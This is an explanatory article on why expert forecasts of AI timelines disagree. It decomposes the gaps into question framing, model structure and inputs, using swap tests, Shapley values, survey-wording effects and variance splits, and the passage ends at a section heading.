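# Why Expert Forecasts About AI Disagree: Separating Question, Model and Data

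## Three ways two forecasts can differ

Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence differ by years, and sometimes by decades, even among people who follow the field closely and read much the same evidence. Forecasters disagree about when AI will take over particular kinds of work, how that will affect economies, and how likely it is to end in catastrophe. Researchers try to explain these differences by breaking forecasts into parts, with methods borrowed largely from statistics, economics and bank risk management. Every forecaster answers a question, using a model of what causes what and data to put into that model. Two forecasters can differ in any of these three parts, and the way to resolve their disagreement depends on which. People who mean different things by "artificial general intelligence" (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work) need to clarify their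 terms, while people who read different growth rates off a chart need better measurements. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field with advice for government agencies, similarly argues that decision-makers need to know whether experts disagree about facts, theoretical models or values.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

A forecast is a statement of how likely something is. For an event that either happens or does not, it is a single probability. For a quantity or a date, it is a probability distribution over the possible values, and forecasters usually report only a few points of it, such as the median and the 20th percentile. The forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below the median, and has a 20% chance of falling below the 20th percentile.

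In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the time horizon AI would reach by the end of the year. A time horizon is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a median of 24 hours for a 50% success rate, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The width of that range reflects Cotra's own uncertainty, not disagreement between forecasters.

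Disagreement is the distance between different people's central forecasts, and it can be much smaller than the uncertainty in any one person's forecast. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August 2026, gives forecasts by three members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for what they call the Automated Coder. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, Lifland's median is January 2030, Kokotajlo's is November 2027 and Halstead's is January 2029. The earliest and latest medians are just over two years apart, while Lifland's own 10th and 90th percentiles, June 2027 and October 2070, are just over 43 years apart.

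Economists who study inflation surveys have found that disagreement between forecasters and the uncertainty of each forecaster can move separately. According to *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026), when inflation runs below the central bank's target, forecasters' central estimates spread out although no individual becomes less confident. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) presents a model in which forecasters who all rely on old information converge on the same long-run average even as each becomes less certain. The methods below therefore explain differences between forecasts but do not establish how confident any forecaster should be.

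### Framing, structure, inputs and what is left over

Framing means everything in the question itself that can change the answer: definitions, wording, time limit and response format. Wording alone can change the dates that experts give in surveys, and definitions can change them a lot. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark tasks with the horizons that OpenAI and Google found for real work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based figure was 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Naam presents this as a criticism of the forecasts, but it also shows how much a definition can matter. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so a forecaster thinking of benchmark tasks starts about five doublings closer to the goal than one thinking of real work.

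Model structure is the set of causes a forecaster thinks matter and how they combine, whether or not they are written as equations. The most common structural dispute about AI timelines is whether progress speeds itself up, so that each doubling of the time horizon comes faster than the one before. Lifland and colleagues report strong disagreement on this, enough to produce vastly different predictions from the same data.

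Inputs are the data and parameter values that go into the structure. They can differ even when forecasters use the same source. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which devised the time horizon, publishes the measurements that most people use. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period from 2019 to 2025, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. A forecaster has to choose a starting year, and choosing 2024 instead of 2019 more than halves the doubling time.

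Some differences between real forecasts fit none of these headings. Some of these come from priors, the probabilities people held before they saw the evidence. Suppose two people see a result that is three times as likely if AGI is near as if it is not. The one who started at 10% should move to 25%, and the one who started at 50% should move to 75%. They agree on how strong the evidence is, but the gap between them has grown from 40 to 50 percentage points.

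Another part is the personal judgement that a forecaster adds to a model. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. Their simpler model gave both of them a median of 2027, and a more complex one gave Lifland 2028 and Jurkovic 2027. Both then adjusted for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics and the wider economy, and Lifland ended at 2030 and Jurkovic at 2028. Most of that two-year gap came from these adjustments. Banks also add judgement to their models. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) lists "management overlays" among the standard ingredients of a credit-loss forecast.

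Finally, forecasts can differ because of noise, the variation that remains when the same forecaster answers the same question again with the same information. Noise is hard to measure in people, who remember their earlier answers, but researchers can rerun an AI forecaster. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) found an average correlation of 97% between forecasts from identical requests. The inputs to forecasts can also be noisy. When METR re-measured 14 models in January 2026, the estimated horizon of GPT-5 rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes such changes mainly to its new set of tasks and to random variation between runs.

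### Two forecasters count doublings

The time horizon is a convenient example because a steady trend makes a forecast easy to calculate. To measure it, METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, fits a curve relating an AI system's success rate to how long the tasks take people, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The number of doublings left before a milestone and the time each will take are enough to calculate when the milestone will be reached.

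Two invented forecasters, Nora and Karl, are asked when AI will be able to do a software engineer's job, and both start from a horizon of one hour.

Nora thinks the description fits once AI can carry out projects that take a person half a working year, about 1,000 hours. That is ten doublings away. She expects the first doubling to take 4 months and each later one to take 10% less time than the one before it, because AI will help to build its successors. Her total is

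4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 26 months.

Karl would not say AI can do a software engineer's job until it can carry out projects of about eight working years, or 16,000 hours, which is fourteen doublings away. He sees no reason for the trend to change and assumes every doubling takes 7 months, so his forecast is 14 × 7 = 98 months. The two forecasts are 72 months apart.

In this example, the number of doublings comes from the definition, which is part of framing. The assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last is part of structure. The length of the first doubling, 4 or 7 months, is an input.

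The figures are made up, but real forecasters have used ones like them. Lifland and Jurkovic also made each successive doubling 10% shorter in the runs of their simulation where growth speeds up. They disagreed about the required horizon by more than Nora and Karl do. Lifland's central value was 10 years of work and Jurkovic's was 1.5 months, roughly six doublings apart. But they had agreed on a written definition of the milestone, so they differed over what it takes to meet that definition, which is an input. Disagreement about the same number can therefore have different sources, depending on why people disagree.

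Nora and Karl share a starting point, but a real forecaster would also have to worry about whether it is accurate. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or more than eight months at Karl's pace. The problem worsens as models improve. In a May 2026 notice on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks then in use.

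### The swap test

A swap test measures how much each component contributes to the disagreement by replacing one component of Nora's forecast with Karl's and seeing how far the answer moves. With three components and two people, there are eight possible combinations, two of which are the original forecasts.

| Doublings needed | First doubling takes | Each doubling 10% shorter | All doublings equal |
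|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 months | 26 months (Nora) | 40 months |
| 14 | 4 months | 31 months | 56 months |
| 10 | 7 months | 46 months | 70 months |
| 14 | 7 months | 54 months | 98 months (Karl) |

How much of the 72-month gap between Nora's and Karl's forecasts comes from their definitions depends on the order in which their assumptions are swapped. If Nora adopts Karl's definition first, her total rises from 26 months to 31, so the definition accounts for 5 months of the gap. If she first adopts his constant doubling time of 7 months and changes the definition last, going from ten doublings to fourteen raises her total from 70 months to 98, so the definition accounts for 28 months.

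Neither calculation contains a mistake. Karl's definition asks for four more doublings, and what four doublings cost depends on how long each one lasts. Under Nora's assumptions the eleventh to fourteenth doublings take between 1.4 months and 1 month each. Under Karl's they take 7 each. Three components allow six orders of swapping, and each order gives a different account of the same gap, here in months:

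| Order of swaps, from Nora to Karl | Definition | Structure | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition, structure, input | 5 | 25 | 42 |
| Definition, input, structure | 5 | 44 | 23 |
| Structure, definition, input | 16 | 14 | 42 |
| Structure, input, definition | 28 | 14 | 30 |
| Input, definition, structure | 8 | 44 | 20 |
| Input, structure, definition | 28 | 24 | 20 |
| Average of all six | 15 | 28 | 29 |

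Every row adds up to 72 because every walk begins at Nora's forecast and ends at Karl's. This makes any single row persuasive. Someone who wants to show that Nora and Karl are talking past each other can swap the definition last and credit it with 39% of the gap, while someone who thinks semantics is a distraction can swap it first and report 7%.

Banks routinely have to explain why two successive runs of a loss forecast differ. Analysts replace the old components with the new ones, one at a time, in a procedure called a walk. The amount attributed to each component can depend on the order of replacement. Mei and Lin (2026) give the simplest case in *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites*. A model predicts that a firm will sell 16 units at $2 each, for $32, but the firm sells 10 units at $1 each, for $10. Substituting the actual price first attributes $16 of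 the $22 error to price and $6 to volume. Substituting the actual volume first attributes $10 to price and $12 to volume.

The error has three parts. The extra dollar on the ten units the firm really sold adds $10, and the six extra units at the real price add $6. The remaining $6 is the extra dollar on the six extra units, and it exists only because both numbers were wrong. A walk has to assign this shared part to one component. Mei and Lin walk down from the larger figure, so it goes to the component the analyst replaces first. In a walk up from Nora's smaller figure, it goes to the component replaced last. If the walk goes down from Karl's 98 months instead, replacing the definition first attributes 28 months to the definition. The terms "first" and "last" are therefore meaningful only once the analyst has said whose forecast the walk starts from.

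### Averaging over the orders

The usual way out is to go through every order and take the mean, as in the bottom row of the table. The result is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a rule for dividing the gains of a group among its members. For component i out of k,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where S runs over every set of components that leaves out i, |S| is the number of components in the set, and v(S) is how many months the forecast moves when the components in S take Karl's values and the rest keep Nora's. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the components in S come before i. With three components the weights are 1/3 when i goes first, 1/6 for each of the two ways it can go second, and 1/3 when it goes last. For the definition this gives 4.8/3 + 16/6 + 8.4/6 + 28/3 = 15 months.

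Averaging began as a rule of thumb, and *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) describes how it later gained a firmer basis. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, list four properties that no other rule combines. The contributions add up to the total, they do not depend on the order of the components, and a component that never changes the outcome gets zero. The contributions are also linear in the quantity being decomposed, so stating the forecast in years instead of months only rescales them. For k components, an exact calculation needs 2ᵏ − 2 hybrid forecasts besides the two originals, which is 6 for three components and 1,022 for ten.

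So averaging settles the question of order. It leaves several choices to the analyst, and they affect the answer.

The breakdown depends partly on how the forecast is divided into components. Suppose someone treats the first doubling time and the shrinkage as a single component, "pace". The definition's share then goes from 15 months to 16, and pace accounts for the other 56. The change is small here but could be larger elsewhere. The division between structure and inputs can also change. Lifland and Jurkovic assigned probabilities to possible shapes for the trend, with Lifland giving 45% to doublings that speed up and Jurkovic 40%. If Nora and Karl did the same, those probabilities would be inputs to a model they shared. The 28 months that the table assigns to structure would then count as a difference in inputs, even though neither of them had changed their mind.

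Another difficulty is that every hybrid has to make sense. Mei and Lin insist on this for bank forecasts, where a new model may not run on old data, and it matters even more when people make the forecasts. Nora may have taken 4 months from the recent data because she thinks the trend is speeding up. The 46-month hybrid in the table combines her accelerating trend with Karl's 7 months, an average over years when, in her view, doublings were slower than they are now. Nobody would hold that combination of views. Mei and Lin advise merging components that depend on each other in this way, which for Nora and Karl means settling for the cruder split of 16 and 56 months.

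Karl's figure is 3.8 times Nora's, and an analyst could just as well split that ratio as the gap in months. The doubling time then contributes a factor of 7/4, or 1.75, whatever the order of the swaps, because it multiplies the whole forecast. The order affects only how the rest of the ratio divides between definition and structure. If Karl had also made a personal judgement to add a flat year for the unforeseen, that year would account for twelve months of the gap in any order, because nothing multiplies it. Its contribution to the ratio, however, would depend on which swaps came before it.

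### Explaining a gap and closing it

If Nora and Karl agreed on a definition, the gap between their forecasts would shrink by an amount that depends on which one they chose. If both adopt Nora's ten doublings, Karl's forecast falls to 70 months and the gap shrinks by 28. If both adopt Karl's fourteen, Nora's rises to 31 and the gap shrinks by 5. The definition's 15 months matches neither result because it is a Shapley value, an average over hypothetical combinations. Someone who wants to know what an agreement would achieve should calculate the effect of that particular change instead.

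When Nora and Karl close a gap by agreeing on a definition, neither learns anything about AI. Nora already thought AI was 26 months away from managing half-year projects, and Karl's assumptions already put it 70 months away, but they had never compared those numbers. Differences in structure or inputs are harder to resolve. Karl may understand that 28 months of the gap come from Nora's expectation that doublings will shorten, and still think she is wrong.

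Forecasts can also converge before anyone has explained why they differed. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, who expected the earliest dates in the AI Futures Project, gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term means, roughly, an AI good enough that a company would do better with automated researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, with most of the speed-up due to AI itself. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November all its authors thought the milestone would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Their model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large, even on Kokotajlo's settings. They looked for the parameter or part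 of the model's structure that was responsible, but reached no firm conclusion.

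## Disagreement that comes from the question

Nora and Karl had each settled on a definition, so switching between the two took one line of arithmetic. Most people who answer a survey about AI have not chosen a definition, and two people who give different numbers may have interpreted the question differently. Survey researchers cannot observe those interpretations, but they can change the wording of the question and measure how much the answers change.

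### Measuring the effect of a question

The most reliable design gives each of two randomly assigned groups a different version of a question. Random groups hold the same beliefs on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the question caused the difference. This design does not show how any one respondent would have answered the other version. To learn that, researchers have to ask the same person both versions, but that person may notice the resemblance and adjust the second answer to fit the first, which makes people look more consistent than they are.

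When a survey can't be rerun, an analyst can translate the existing forecasts to a common milestone, as when Karl's assumptions gave 70 months for Nora's half-year projects. This takes little work, but it requires forecasters to have supplied enough of their reasoning or their probability distribution. Any assumptions the analyst makes to fill gaps become part of the result.

### Every task or every occupation

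Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, and these surveys supply much of the evidence on framing. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. They forecast dates three years ago, before most of the progress that forecasters now argue about, but the experiments in the questionnaire are still useful.

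Some respondents gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others gave dates for "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were asked to consider only what is feasible and ignore whether anyone adopts it.

The two milestones ought to fall at about the same time. A surgeon's occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do a surgeon's. Yet the 1,714 people who answered about tasks gave a 50% chance by 2047, and the 774 who answered about occupations gave a 50% chance by 2116. Earlier waves had similar gaps:

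| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) do not know what causes the gap, but their preprint discusses several possible explanations. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents to the occupation question had first given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking through hard cases may have led them to give later dates. They may also have pictured physical work where the others did not, or forecast adoption despite being told not to.

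Dividing the 69-year gap among its causes would take a swap test on the questionnaire itself. The definition, the clause about disruption and the preceding questions about single jobs can be combined into eight versions, and the survey used two of them. Testing the other six would show how much each difference contributes, though the problems of order that Nora and Karl ran into would apply here too. Until someone does that, the gap shows that wording matters a great deal, but not which differences in wording are responsible.

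People who cite the survey rarely mention the later date, for occupations. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results. Of the seven that gave a date for human-level AI, six gave only the task date and one gave both. More recently, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* and *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts on the prospect of conscious AI, both used the task dates, 2061 and 2047, to describe how researchers' timelines had shortened.

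### Fixing the year or fixing the probability

Grace's survey also varied the form of the answer. Half the respondents received probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take for the milestone to have each chance of being reached. The other half received periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and estimated the probability of reaching the milestone within each. A forecaster with a clear distribution in mind would describe the same curve either way.

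The respondents did not. For high-level machine intelligence, people who supplied years reached a 50% chance after 17 years and people who supplied probabilities reached it after 34. Adamczewski also published the raw median answers, which need no curve fitting:

| Probabilities fixed, respondent supplies years | Years fixed, respondent supplies probability |
|---|---|
| 10% chance within 5 years | 10% chance within 10 years |
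| 50% chance within 20 years | 30% chance within 20 years |
| 90% chance within 50 years | 50% chance within 40 years |

The typical respondent in one group gave a 50% chance within twenty years, while the typical respondent in the other gave 30%. Grace and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in 2016 and 2022. They do not know which question format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally, and the published date of 2047 is a compromise between them.

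The two question formats gave forecasts 17 years apart, more than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023. The movement can still be real. Both waves used both formats in the same way, so any consistent bias from the formats largely cancels out when the waves are compared. In 2023, even the format that gave later dates produced a forecast of 34 years, less than the 2022 combined forecast of 37 years. A survey can therefore be a fair guide to the direction in which opinion is moving even when it is a poor guide to the date.

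Answers given in years also have no upper limit, so a few very distant dates can raise the mean far above the median. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and the US public about AI consciousness, again fixing either the date or the probability, and had them guess how each group would answer. When members of the public guessed the year that the public would name, their median was 2050 and their mean was 2118. When they guessed a percentage, the median was 40 and the mean 44. Grace's survey had a much larger gap for answers in years. The median answer for a 50% chance of automating every occupation was 70 years, and the mean was about 784,000.

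### From raw answers to a headline date

Each respondent in Grace's survey gave three points on a probability curve. To fill in the rest, Grace's team fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. Such a curve can pass through two points exactly but usually not three, and Adamczewski found that the fitting procedure often matched two and ignored the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777. By this measure, more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

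The combined forecast hardly changed when Adamczewski replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass through all three points, or tried other standard distributions and another measure of fit. This may be because most of the original fits were acceptable, though Adamczewski does not claim to fully understand why the effect is so small.

How the analyst combines the individual curves matters much more. Grace's team took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. Suppose five people give 1%, 1%, 2%, 60% and 90% for some date. Their mean is about 31% and their median is 2%, and a report could present either as what experts think. Respondents' opinions about occupations split in this way. For 2040 and 2060, most gave very low probabilities while a minority gave high ones. For 2080 and 2100, answers clustered near zero and near certainty.

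With the mean, the forecast for occupations reached 20% in 2051 and 80% in 2843. Adamczewski instead took medians and pooled the answers about tasks and occupations, with equal weight, into one estimate, which reaches 20% in 2048 and 80% in 2103. Pooling stops readers from picking the question that suits them, but it also averages over the disagreement that most needs explaining. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median improves on the mean.

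Individual forecasts varied widely around the pooled estimate. For automation by 2048, a quarter of respondents gave a probability below 1% and a quarter gave one above 60%. Some of this spread comes from framing, because respondents answered different questions in different formats. Adamczewski notes that a purist might therefore call expert opinion undefined or unstable instead of divided. Yet when Grace and colleagues asked 671 of the researchers how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of high-level machine intelligence, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

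Grace ran a fourth wave in 2024. In October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods described its results as "coming soon".

### Extinction in percentages and in odds

Forecasts of catastrophe are even more sensitive to format, at least among the general public. In 2023, Ezra Karger and colleagues reported the results of a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament on threats to humanity, together with a survey of 912 college graduates. The graduates' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, and for extinction caused by AI it was 2%.

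In a follow-up, the researchers gave people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin toss, a 1 in 300,000 lifetime risk of dying from lightning and a newborn's 1 in 10 million chance of becoming US president. Respondents then completed the phrase "1 in X". The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. These are 750,000 times lower than 5% and 600,000 times lower than 2%, respectively.

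The follow-up asked people for odds instead of percentages, and it first showed them examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning or a newborn becoming president. Either change could have lowered their estimates. The percentage format can also affect answers, because people tend to enter whole numbers between 1 and 99. To separate the effects, researchers could cross the two changes, so that some people see the rare examples and answer in percentages while others see only everyday examples and answer in odds.

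The graduates' 5% clearly did not record a settled belief, but Grace argues in the AI Impacts *FAQ* that the same is probably not true of experts' answers. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers' median probability of extinction or a similarly severe outcome was 5% on most versions of the question. A researcher who meant one in a million and felt obliged to type a whole number would have typed 0 or 1. Many respondents gave 10% or more, which is hard to read as an attempt to express a tiny number. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher figures than those who had not, whereas an effect of the question's format ought to fade as people think. Grace also knows of only one time anyone has observed the effect. These are good reasons to doubt that experts' estimates would fall by a factor of 750,000, but weaker reasons to doubt a fall by a factor of ten, which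 would still change how governments ought to read the number.

Smaller changes of wording did affect the researchers' answers. One group estimated the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median answer was 5%. Another group estimated the probability that human inability to control advanced AI causes such an outcome, and their median was 10%. The second probability cannot be higher than the first, because every case that fits the second description also fits the first. Naming a cause in the question seems to help people imagine the outcome.

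Another group answered the general question with a limit of 100 years. A time limit can only exclude cases, but the median stayed at 5%. Either the respondents thought nearly all the risk falls within a century, or they chose the same round number without much regard to the period. Disagreement also depends on how broadly the outcome is defined, and a wider definition of catastrophe brings worried and sceptical forecasters closer together.

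### A forecast about other people's answers

A question can also mislead the people who wrote it. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects forecasts from more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and 1,400 members of the public. According to its first report, from November 2025, the average expert saw a 28% chance of "slow" AI progress by 2030 and a 23% chance of "rapid" progress, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer.

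The panellists read three descriptions of the world in 2030 and estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would pick each as the best match at the end of that year. None of them gave a probability for either scenario. A footnote in the report described the estimates as the probability that panellists would choose a scenario, so the text, the footnote and the questionnaire described three different quantities.

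A reader of the report spotted the mismatch, and a pseudonymous blogger then worked through an example. Take an expert who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert trusts the panel, though not completely, and expects 90% of panellists to pick "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to pick it if not. The expected share is

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 36%.

The institute scored answers by squared error, under which the best answer is the expected share, so this expert should write 36. Under absolute error, the best answer would be the median outcome, 20. The same belief can therefore lead the expert to answer 23, 36 or 20, depending on the question and the scoring rule.

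An expert's probability of rapid progress, p, can also be calculated from their answer. Suppose the answer is 23. If the expert expects 90% of the panel to choose rapid progress if it happens and 20% otherwise, then 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.23, and p is about 4%. If the expert expects the panel to be slow to recognise rapid progress, with 60% choosing it if it happens and nobody otherwise, p is about 38%. The published figure is not enough to tell which of these experts was typical.

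The institute accepted the criticism and changed the report within weeks. In the revised text, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute also agreed to make clear that each scenario was only the best match of three, because a world with far less progress than the "slow" description would still count as slow. Its researchers defended the design on the grounds that forecasts of a vote can be scored in 2030, unlike private opinions about whether progress was rapid, and that scoring rewards careful answers. They also pointed out that each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence.

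Both points are fair, but the correction changed only how the data were described. The scenarios filled more than three pages, and at least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted answering as if the question were about their own probability. If others did the same, the 23% mixes probabilities with predicted vote shares in unknown proportions. A better questionnaire would ask for the respondent's own probability and then the expected vote. The difference between the two would show how far each panellist trusts the panel.

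### What has to happen for AGI to arrive

Public forecasts of AGI are harder to compare than survey answers, because each speaker chooses the question as well as the answer. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and see much of the same internal evidence, but they define AGI differently. Legg speaks of "Minimal AGI", an AI that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. According to *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, 2026), in November 2026 he provisionally put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at 65%. Hassabis uses "AGI" only for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, including those of the greatest scientists. As one test, he has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. According to *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, 2026), Hassabis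 in October 2026 expected AGI within two to three years.

Legg's date is earlier than Hassabis's, but Legg's milestone is also easier to reach, so the dates don't show which of them is more optimistic about the pace of progress. Legg may expect Hassabis's milestone earlier than Hassabis does, later, or at the same time. To find out, someone would have to ask each of them when they expect the other's milestone.

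Forecasting platforms and panels need a rule for deciding who was right, and that rule becomes the definition of the term. Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast public events, has a question on when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". To qualify, a single system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a complicated model car, and reach set scores on a broad knowledge exam and on programming problems. An AI that could run a law firm but not assemble the car would fail. *Futures with Digital Minds* reports that the median forecast on this question was 2055 in January 2022 and 2033 in June 2025.

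LEAP's definition of AGI excludes physical work. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), which reports a survey from April and May 2026, defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A footnote to the same post sets a higher standard, "the top human performance" on most such tasks. AGI counts as having arrived once more than half of the panellists agree that it has.

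In LEAP, the median expert expected the panel to recognise AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047. Both years are conditional forecasts, which assume that the panel recognises AGI before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the overall chance reaches 50% at the 62.5% point of the conditional distribution (0.5 / 0.8). The experts' conditional 75% point was 2065. Treating the experts' figures as one person's forecast and drawing a straight line between 2050 and 2065 gives an unconditional median of about 2057. Comparing LEAP's 2050 with an unconditional date from another source therefore adds about seven years of apparent disagreement, only because the questions differ.

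Metaculus's 2033 and LEAP's 2050 also come from different people at different times, so the rules alone cannot account for the 17 years between them. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, XPT, offers a cleaner comparison because one group of superforecasters answered several questions. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that they gave a 50% chance that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, where AGI meant that cheap AI could fully substitute for human labour or would have some comparably profound effect. Under a single definition, the probability for 2070 should be at least as high as for 2060, but it was 37 percentage points lower. The same superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, a forecast that depends partly on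 Bostrom's judgment as well as on progress in AI.

### Banning the contested word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a test for whether two people disagree about the world or only about a word. They stop using the contested word and try to restate their disagreement without it. If they find a new sentence that one accepts and the other rejects, and that captures part of their original dispute, the dispute was at least partly real. If they find none, it was verbal.

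If Nora and Karl stop using the phrase "do a software engineer's job", they still disagree about when AI will complete projects of a given length. Their forecasts are 44 months apart for projects of half a working year and 67 months apart for projects of eight working years. Their disagreement is therefore real, but its size depends on what they replace the phrase with.

Banning a disputed term assumes that the replacement words are clearer, and in forecasts about AI they often are not. LEAP described its three scenarios in pages of concrete detail without using the term AGI. Some panellists still thought that the slow scenario had already happened when they read it, while one critic thought it was close to AGI. They disagreed about present systems, or about phrases such as "competent human assistant", and those phrases would have to be replaced too. Grace's questions also avoided the term,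 yet the forecasts for "tasks" and "occupations" were 69 years apart. Forecasters can keep replacing words until they reach something countable, such as the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, but by then the question may leave out much of what they cared about.

Chalmers saw another limit to this test, which is that some concepts may be so basic that no simpler words exist for restating a dispute about them. Two people who differ over whether an AI's values are good, or whether it is conscious, may disagree about something real even if they can't find a neutral sentence to argue about, so failing to find one doesn't prove that their dispute is only about words.

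The test also works only when two people are talking to each other and hold stable views. A survey respondent whose answer moves from 50% to 30% with the format has no fixed position for a translation to preserve. People seldom argue openly about definitions in live arguments, and such disputes make up only a small share of the conflicts in podcast debates about AI. Legg and Hassabis can still be using one word for two things, since meanings can differ without anyone objecting.

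Even a purely verbal dispute can have consequences, as Chalmers acknowledged, because rules and money can depend on what a word means. An agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025 required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that AGI had arrived, and some of Microsoft's rights would end once the panel did so. The two companies could have agreed on every fact about what a system can do and still disagreed about whether it was AGI.

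## Splitting the spread of a whole panel

The swap test compares two forecasts at a time, but a panel of 121 experts contains 7,260 pairs, too many to explain one by one. The test also ignores the experts' uncertainty about their own answers, because it moves only central forecasts. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability, addresses both problems by dividing the spread of the panel's pooled forecasts into the uncertainty within each expert's forecast and the differences between experts. If the forecasts are conditional on how AI develops, the law can also be used to estimate whether the panel disagrees more about how fast AI will improve or about what AI will do to the economy.

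### The law of total variance

Variance is the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. Suppose one forecaster expects 2% growth and another expects 4%, each with a standard deviation of one point. Pick one of them at random and draw an outcome from that person's distribution. Over many draws the variance is 2. Half of it is the forecasters' own uncertainty (1² = 1), and half arises because each central forecast lies one point from their average of 3% (1² = 1). In general,

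V[Y] = E[V[Y | I]] + V[E[Y | I]],

where Y is the outcome, I is the forecaster picked, V is a variance and E is an average. E[V[Y | I]] is the within-forecaster variance and V[E[Y | I]] is the between-forecaster variance.

Climate scientists made a similar split well before anyone tried it on AI. In 2009 Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton divided the spread of temperature projections among natural variability, differences between climate models and differences between emissions scenarios. Variability and model differences accounted for most of the spread over the next few decades, while emissions scenarios dominated for global temperature by the end of the century. Hawkins and Sutton treated the scenarios as equally likely, but AI forecasters can give each scenario their own probability, which adds another source of disagreement.

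### A survey that separates pace from effects

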